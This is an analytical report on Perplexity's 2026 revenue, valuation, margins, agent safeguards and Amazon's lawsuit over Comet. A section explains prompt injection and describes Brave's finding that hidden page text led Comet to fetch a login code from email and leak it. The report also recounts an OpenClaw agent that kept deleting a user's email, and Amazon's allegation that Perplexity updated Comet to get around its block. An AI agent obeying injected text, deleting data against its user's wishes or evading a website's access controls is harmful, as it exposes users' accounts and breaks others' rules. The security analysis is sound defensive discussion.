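| Mid-November | Just over $1 billion | $83 million | Chief executive's statement |

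The April estimate is the weakest. Sacra's *Perplexity*, a company profile, puts annualised revenue at $454 million in March, 354% higher than a year earlier. Asplund gives the same growth rate for the $500 million in April. Both could be true, but one percentage was probably carried over from the other.

Annualised revenue is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, so a company that passes $1 billion on this measure in November hasn't earned $1 billion that year. If revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table, Perplexity will take in roughly $650 million in 2026. The measure is also less reliable for credits than for subscriptions, because a customer who buys $500 of credits for one large project may not buy any the following month.

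The 50% rise reported for March implies annualised revenue of about $300 million in February, so the business was already growing before Computer, which went on sale three days before the end of that month. After the March jump, revenue grew by an average of about 10% a month until November. Asplund estimates that growth had been below 10% a month in the second half of 2025. Computer and the new prices seem to have produced one large jump, followed by growth only a little faster than before.

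The jump was worth about $12.5 million in monthly revenue. About 62,000 new Max subscriptions at $200 a month could account for all of it, but Perplexity hasn't published how much came from subscriptions, credits or business customers.

### Nvidia's talks and plans for a listing

The Information reported in August that Nvidia was discussing an investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion. Nvidia had first considered paying to license some of Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff. Huxiu reported that the funding round would be in the billions of dollars. Neither company confirmed the talks, according to Free Press Journal.

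As of early December, there was still no public report that the deal had closed. In November, Everything-PR's *Who Owns Perplexity?* (2026) gave $20 billion as the last confirmed valuation. Figures of about $21 billion and $23 billion have also circulated for a round in early 2026. *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) compared prices on four investment platforms with official filings and traced most of the quoted valuations to a single round in 2025.

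At a $30 billion valuation, investors would have been paying 40 times Perplexity's annualised revenue in August, or 30 times the November figure. That price makes sense only if they expect much more growth and a reasonable profit on it. Nvidia might also get part of its money back as orders, because Computer's tasks use a lot of computing power and Perplexity has agreed to use Nvidia's processors and to rent its chips through the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia's interest is therefore weaker evidence about Perplexity's future profits than the same offer from a pension fund would be.

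Perplexity's plans to go public have also changed. In June, Srinivas told CNBC that the company planned to list in 2028 whatever happened to Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, said that keeping 2028 as the earliest date had helped it build a healthy business (The Straits Times, *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports*, 2026). By mid-November, Srinivas thought 2027 was possible (Dobler, *Srinivas*, 2026). A listing would require Perplexity to publish audited accounts, including the cost of providing its services.

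### How much of the revenue Perplexity keeps

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Perplexity's direct costs include what the AI labs charge it and its own servers, but not engineers' salaries or marketing. Perplexity hasn't published its gross margin, and Sacra's profile doesn't estimate it, although the profile notes that an agent's work costs more per query than a search.

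An illustration shows why this matters. Suppose that models are Perplexity's only direct cost and take 60 cents of every dollar it earns, which leaves a gross margin of 40%. If the suppliers raise their prices by 20%, the same models cost 72 cents and the margin falls to 28%. The effect depends heavily on the starting point:

| Model costs per $1 of sales | Gross margin | Gross margin after a 20% price rise |
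|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 70% | 64% |
| 60 cents | 40% | 28% |
| 80 cents | 20% | 4% |

In the middle row, gross profit would fall by $120 million a year on $1 billion of revenue. Perplexity could recover that by raising prices 12%, if customers bought as much as before. Metering makes this easier because the company can change the price of a credit or the number of credits a task uses. But customers who can get a similar report from Claude Cowork might not accept the increase, especially if Anthropic keeps its subscription price the same.

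Using cheaper models would help more. If Perplexity moved half of its $600 million model spending to models that cost a third as much, as it says its orchestrator does, its model costs would fall from 60 cents to 40 cents per dollar of sales. Its gross margin would rise to 60%, and a 20% increase in the labs' prices would then reduce it only to 54%. This assumes the cheaper models work well enough to keep customers.

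Revenue can also grow much faster than gross profit. Suppose Perplexity earned $250 million from search at a gross margin of 70%, then grew to $1 billion by selling agents while its overall margin fell to 28%. Its revenue would have quadrupled, but its gross profit would have risen by only 60%, from $175 million to $280 million. These margins are invented, but a company's overall margin is likely to fall when it adds a service that costs more to run.

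The bonus credits create a similar problem with new customers. A new Max subscriber pays $200 for the first month and gets 45,000 credits, worth $450 at the standard price. If each dollar's worth of credits costs Perplexity 60 cents to provide, a customer who uses them all costs it $270. The subscription adds to annualised revenue immediately, but Perplexity makes money on that customer only if they stay.

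### What growth says about using many models

The growth is good evidence that people want what Computer does. Revenue more than doubled again between March and November, by which time customers had had plenty of time to compare Computer with the labs' own agents. That makes the growth harder to attribute to curiosity, which could explain one strong month, especially for a heavily publicised product.

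It is much weaker evidence that they want many models, because several other things changed at about the same time. The Financial Times linked the March jump to both the agent and the new pricing. Perplexity had also limited Pro subscribers to 200 searches a day and 20 in-depth research reports a month, which pushed heavy users towards Max, according to Asplund. Demand for agents was also rising everywhere. Anthropic, whose agents use only Claude, grew so fast in the spring that it ran short of computing power.

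Revenue from credits is also an imperfect measure of value. A customer who spent $200 on a failed bug fix would add more to Perplexity's revenue than 20 people who each got a good report for $9. If a better planner solved the same problems in half the steps, customers would be happier, but Perplexity's revenue might fall, at least until they gave Computer more work.

Srinivas's statistic about business users who choose several models in a day is more relevant, but he gave it just after Computer launched. It also describes people choosing models themselves, whereas Computer's main promise is to choose for them.

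Perplexity could test the value of the mix of models directly by randomly assigning new customers to one of two versions of Computer, one that uses models from every lab and one that uses a single lab's models for all the language work. Both would have the same search index, connectors and prices. Perplexity could then compare how many results customers accept without corrections, what each accepted result costs, and how many customers are still paying after three months. If the two groups did equally well, the growth would be due to the rest of the product.

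## Acting in users' accounts and on other companies' websites

Computer needs far more access to its users' affairs than an answer engine, which only reads public web pages and writes a reply. To email the payroll firm's report to the sales team, it needs permission to send messages from the owner's account, and to renew a software licence, it needs a way to pay. A mistake in either task can take effect before anyone notices.

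An agent with permission to read a user's mailbox can see old contracts and bank statements. It may also be able to get into the user's other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email. If it also has permission to change the mailbox, it can delete those messages or send new ones in the user's name.

### Why Perplexity said the cloud was safer

In February 2026, Perplexity based its safety argument mostly on where the agent runs. Srinivas compared OpenClaw's access to its user's machine to malware. Computer instead ran in a sandbox, an isolated workspace on Perplexity's servers. According to VentureBeat, Perplexity said a security failure there could not spread to the user's device or main network. Srinivas told Goldman that this made Computer safer and more dependable, and that using it was more like giving work to a colleague on Slack than watching an AI take over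 the screen.

That week, in an incident that seemed to prove the point, OpenClaw would not stop deleting Summer Yue's email. Yue wrote of running to the Mac mini "like I was diffusing a bomb".

Isolating the workspace limits the damage from many accidents. If one of Computer's subagents runs a command that wipes the workspace's disk, the task's files are lost, but the payroll records on the owner's laptop are unaffected. A malicious program that the agent downloads by mistake should also be confined to the workspace.

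But most people's email is stored on a mail provider's servers, and an agent reaches it by logging in. Computer's Gmail connector gives an agent in the workspace similar access, so it could delete the same messages without touching the user's computer. Isolation would therefore have done little to prevent the accident that made OpenClaw look so dangerous. A connection that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented it, as would a rule that the agent must ask first. Computer's approval requests probably protect an inbox better than its isolated workspace does.

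Running the agent in the cloud also adds a risk, because a flaw in a service that manages connections for many customers could expose all of their accounts, whereas a badly configured Mac mini exposes only one person's.

### Personal Computer and its safeguards

Two weeks after making this argument, Perplexity announced Personal Computer. The software runs around the clock on a Mac mini supplied by the customer and gives Perplexity's cloud agent constant access to the machine's files, apps and open sessions. The Next Web reported that the software could watch for triggers and keep working while the user was away. This is close to the arrangement Srinivas had criticised, which also used a Mac mini.

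Perplexity's case for Personal Computer therefore had to rest on controls over the agent instead of distance from the user's files. It announced three in March, and added an on-device privacy filter in September:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for sensitive actions | Sending, buying or deleting without consent | The software misjudges what is sensitive, or the user approves without reading |
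| Audit trail of each session | Mistakes that nobody can trace | The harm has already happened |
| Kill switch | Long runs of unwanted actions | Nobody is watching when the run starts |
| On-device filter | Private text reaching cloud models | The filter misses something, or the user lets it through |

The kill switch is least useful for the work Personal Computer is meant to do, because an agent that works overnight can make mistakes for hours before its owner wakes up. That leaves approvals as the main protection, but each request interrupts the user, and someone who gets 30 a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

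macOS provides a further check on local agents. Jon Staff of Perplexity told Nuñez that when it blocks an action, the agent has to ask the user for permission. Perplexity did not offer a "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without such restrictions, but Staff said he would not be surprised if the company eventually allowed it for some people. That suggests at least some customers find the interruptions annoying.

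Perplexity also tried to make the cloud workspace safer with SPACE, which it introduced in July. Dotson (2026) reports in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* that the company first evaluated existing sandboxes and found that many isolated their contents well but left passwords and keys exposed, while others suited only short jobs. SPACE sessions can pause, resume or branch into several sandboxes, which helps with tasks that last for months.

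Any program running in the workspace might copy an exposed key and use it elsewhere, long after the task has ended. Hiding the key prevents that theft, but the agent could still misuse the account during the task because it still needs a way to use the account.

### What the privacy filter does

The September filter, which Perplexity calls Privacy Gate, deals with the separate risk that private text will reach a cloud model. In hybrid compute, it checks anything bound for the cloud for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user can keep that part of the task on the Mac. Voorhees, who saw a demonstration but had not used the feature, notes that users can also choose to send the flagged data to a cloud model.

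In an organisation, an administrator can set one policy for everyone and inspect a record of the data that left each device. This should work better than leaving the decision to employees who are under time pressure.

Even if the filter works well, it can let sensitive passages through. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 98% of them and that a large task contains 50. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so it would miss at least one in nearly two-thirds of such tasks. The filter is a second line of defence, though, because hybrid compute is already supposed to send work on private files to the local model.

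A filter that looks for personal details may also miss secrets that contain none. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer revised a brief using privileged files on a Mac while a cloud agent researched public case law. Perplexity said that only anonymised legal questions left the machine. But a question with no names in it could still reveal the lawyer's strategy, or identify the client if the facts are unusual enough.

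### Instructions hidden in web pages

All these safeguards are less reliable when someone tries to trick the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and the model takes the text as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot always tell which parts to obey. A page about payroll prices could contain text, hidden from human readers, with an instruction to look up the firm's customer list and send it somewhere.

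In August 2025, soon after Comet's release, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text on a page could get Comet's assistant to fetch a login code from the user's email and give it away, even though the user had only asked for a summary of the page. Perplexity issued a fix and later revised it, but Brave said neither version fully solved the problem. Perplexity has since described several layers of defence, including software that looks for hostile text and a confirmation step before sensitive actions.

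Amazon used such findings against Perplexity. In a letter to Srinivas that October, Amazon (2025) cited reports of prompt injection in Comet. In its later complaint, it cited press reports that Comet was vulnerable to hijacking and phishing, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon had commercial reasons to raise the subject, but the risk to its customers' accounts was real.

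An isolated workspace gives little protection here, because the attacker wants the agent to use its legitimate access. Dividing the work among subagents could help more. If the subagent that reads competitors' websites has no access to email, a hostile page can't make it send any. But the subagent writes its findings to a file that the orchestrator reads. If the hostile instruction ends up in that file, the orchestrator could follow it, and the orchestrator may have more access than the subagent.

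Using many models makes this harder to manage because an attacker needs to fool only one of the models that read outside text, which may be a cheap one that Perplexity chose for its speed. Perplexity would also have to repeat its security tests whenever it changed a model, since a new planner might work better than the old one but be easier to trick.

### Who is answerable for a shared task?

If the attack on the payroll firm succeeded, Gemini might have read the hostile page, GPT planned the next step and Claude written the email. The customer's contract is with Perplexity, so a complaint would presumably start there. If Perplexity blamed one of the models, the lab that made it could reply that Perplexity had chosen the model, written its instructions and given it access to the email account. A complaint about Claude Cowork would be simpler, because one company made both the model and the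 harness.

Perplexity also spreads the customer's data among several companies. Each model maker receives whatever its model needs, and the planner's maker probably receives the most because the planner reads the other models' results. How long each company keeps the data depends on its terms with Perplexity. When Perplexity adds a supplier, another company may receive the data. Open-weight models can limit this spread because Perplexity can run them without sending the data to their developers.

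Perplexity's answers about its use of data were clearer for businesses than for individuals. Staff told Nuñez that business contracts can rule out keeping any data, and that other customers have an incognito mode and a setting to opt out of training. A spokesperson said Perplexity was "not using it for post training" anywhere, but promised to provide details about non-business accounts later.

On 30 November, a class action accused Perplexity of a privacy lapse in its Comet browser. The dispute is over how well the browser's setting for access to browsing history works, according to *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026).

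In August, a federal appeals court said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an agent does. The court was deciding Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, in which Perplexity argued that an agent's user is the one responsible for its visit to a website.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon and Perplexity had argued about shopping agents before Comet existed. Amazon said in its letter that Perplexity had once placed orders through Amazon accounts it managed itself, which could make it hard for customers to return goods. Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. Then Comet began logging in to customers' own accounts. Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and the complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it.

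Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. It mainly accused the company of committing computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a short line of text. Perplexity had declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

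Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. One executive accused Amazon of insisting that "your personal shopper" must work for Amazon rather than for the customer. Perplexity also said that users' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was protecting its advertising. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon has its own shopping agents, including Rufus and Buy For Me.

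The comparison with a personal shopper supports only part of Perplexity's case. Customers can hire whomever they like, but a shop can usually see who has come in and can ask a hired shopper to leave. Amazon instead compared agents to food delivery and travel services, which identify themselves to restaurants and airlines. That comparison is also imperfect, because Comet buys through the customer's own account, which makes it more like an ordinary browser than a delivery company that takes orders for a restaurant's food.

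### What the courts decided

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she called the question close. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Chesney delayed the order for a week. On 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

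The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A 2016 precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let a website revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

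On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because of how Comet works. The law firm WSGR sets out the court's account of the process:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

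Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the assistant was a tool and that "whoever" in the act refers to a person. The act is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminally liable just for using an AI browser. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because that case was mainly about authorisation and had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers.

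Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Perplexity's win was narrower than its broadest argument. The court agreed that the user is the one who enters Amazon's site, but it did not hold that an agent may do whatever its user may do. It said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

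That footnote could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The same appeals court sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon seems to be taking a similar route. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If the statement was about whether those servers contacted Amazon, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling depended. There was no public report of a decision on the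 new complaint by early December 2026. Until there is a decision, no injunction keeps Comet out of Amazon's store, but Perplexity could still lose the case.

The ruling may also leave users worse off, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon is unlikely to sue many of its own customers, but it could suspend their accounts.

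### The safer design may be the weaker one in court

Unlike Comet, Computer uses a cloud browser, so its requests to a shop's website presumably come from a server that Perplexity controls. The August ruling doesn't cover such requests. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might reach a different result if an agent contacts a website directly, and WSGR advises companies to avoid such connections.

So the cloud design that Srinivas called safer in February gives Perplexity less legal protection than an agent on the user's own machine. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Perplexity's local products fit that pattern, although the company has presented them mainly as a way to protect privacy. Mistakes can do more damage on the user's machine as these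 products carry out more of a task there.

### Websites can refuse too

Winning in court doesn't oblige a website to serve an agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon filed the new complaint the next day. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told other news outlets that agents also bypass its personalised shopping pages. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle is good for the customer, but it skips the other products Amazon wants to sell.

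An orchestrator therefore needs permission from the labs to use their models, and from websites and online services to carry out the actions those models choose. Perplexity can keep another model ready in case it loses one, but it can't substitute another service for the one that holds a user's account or data. Somebody who wants to reorder printer ink from an Amazon account, with its saved address and order history, won't be satisfied with a different shop, and a connector to another mail service can't find a message that is in Gmail.

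The block on Muse shows that large companies face this problem too, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic could as well. Companies have an advantage if they own the services people want their agents to use, as Google does with Gmail and Amazon with its store. Large companies may also have more to offer a website in exchange for access. Perplexity said in February that it had taken no money from its shopping integrations, so it might have to start by paying websites for access.

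Perplexity could identify its agents and negotiate with sites one at a time, as it once agreed to do with Amazon. But any site that can recognise an agent can block it, and Computer would then have to return the job to the customer unfinished, whichever models it had used.
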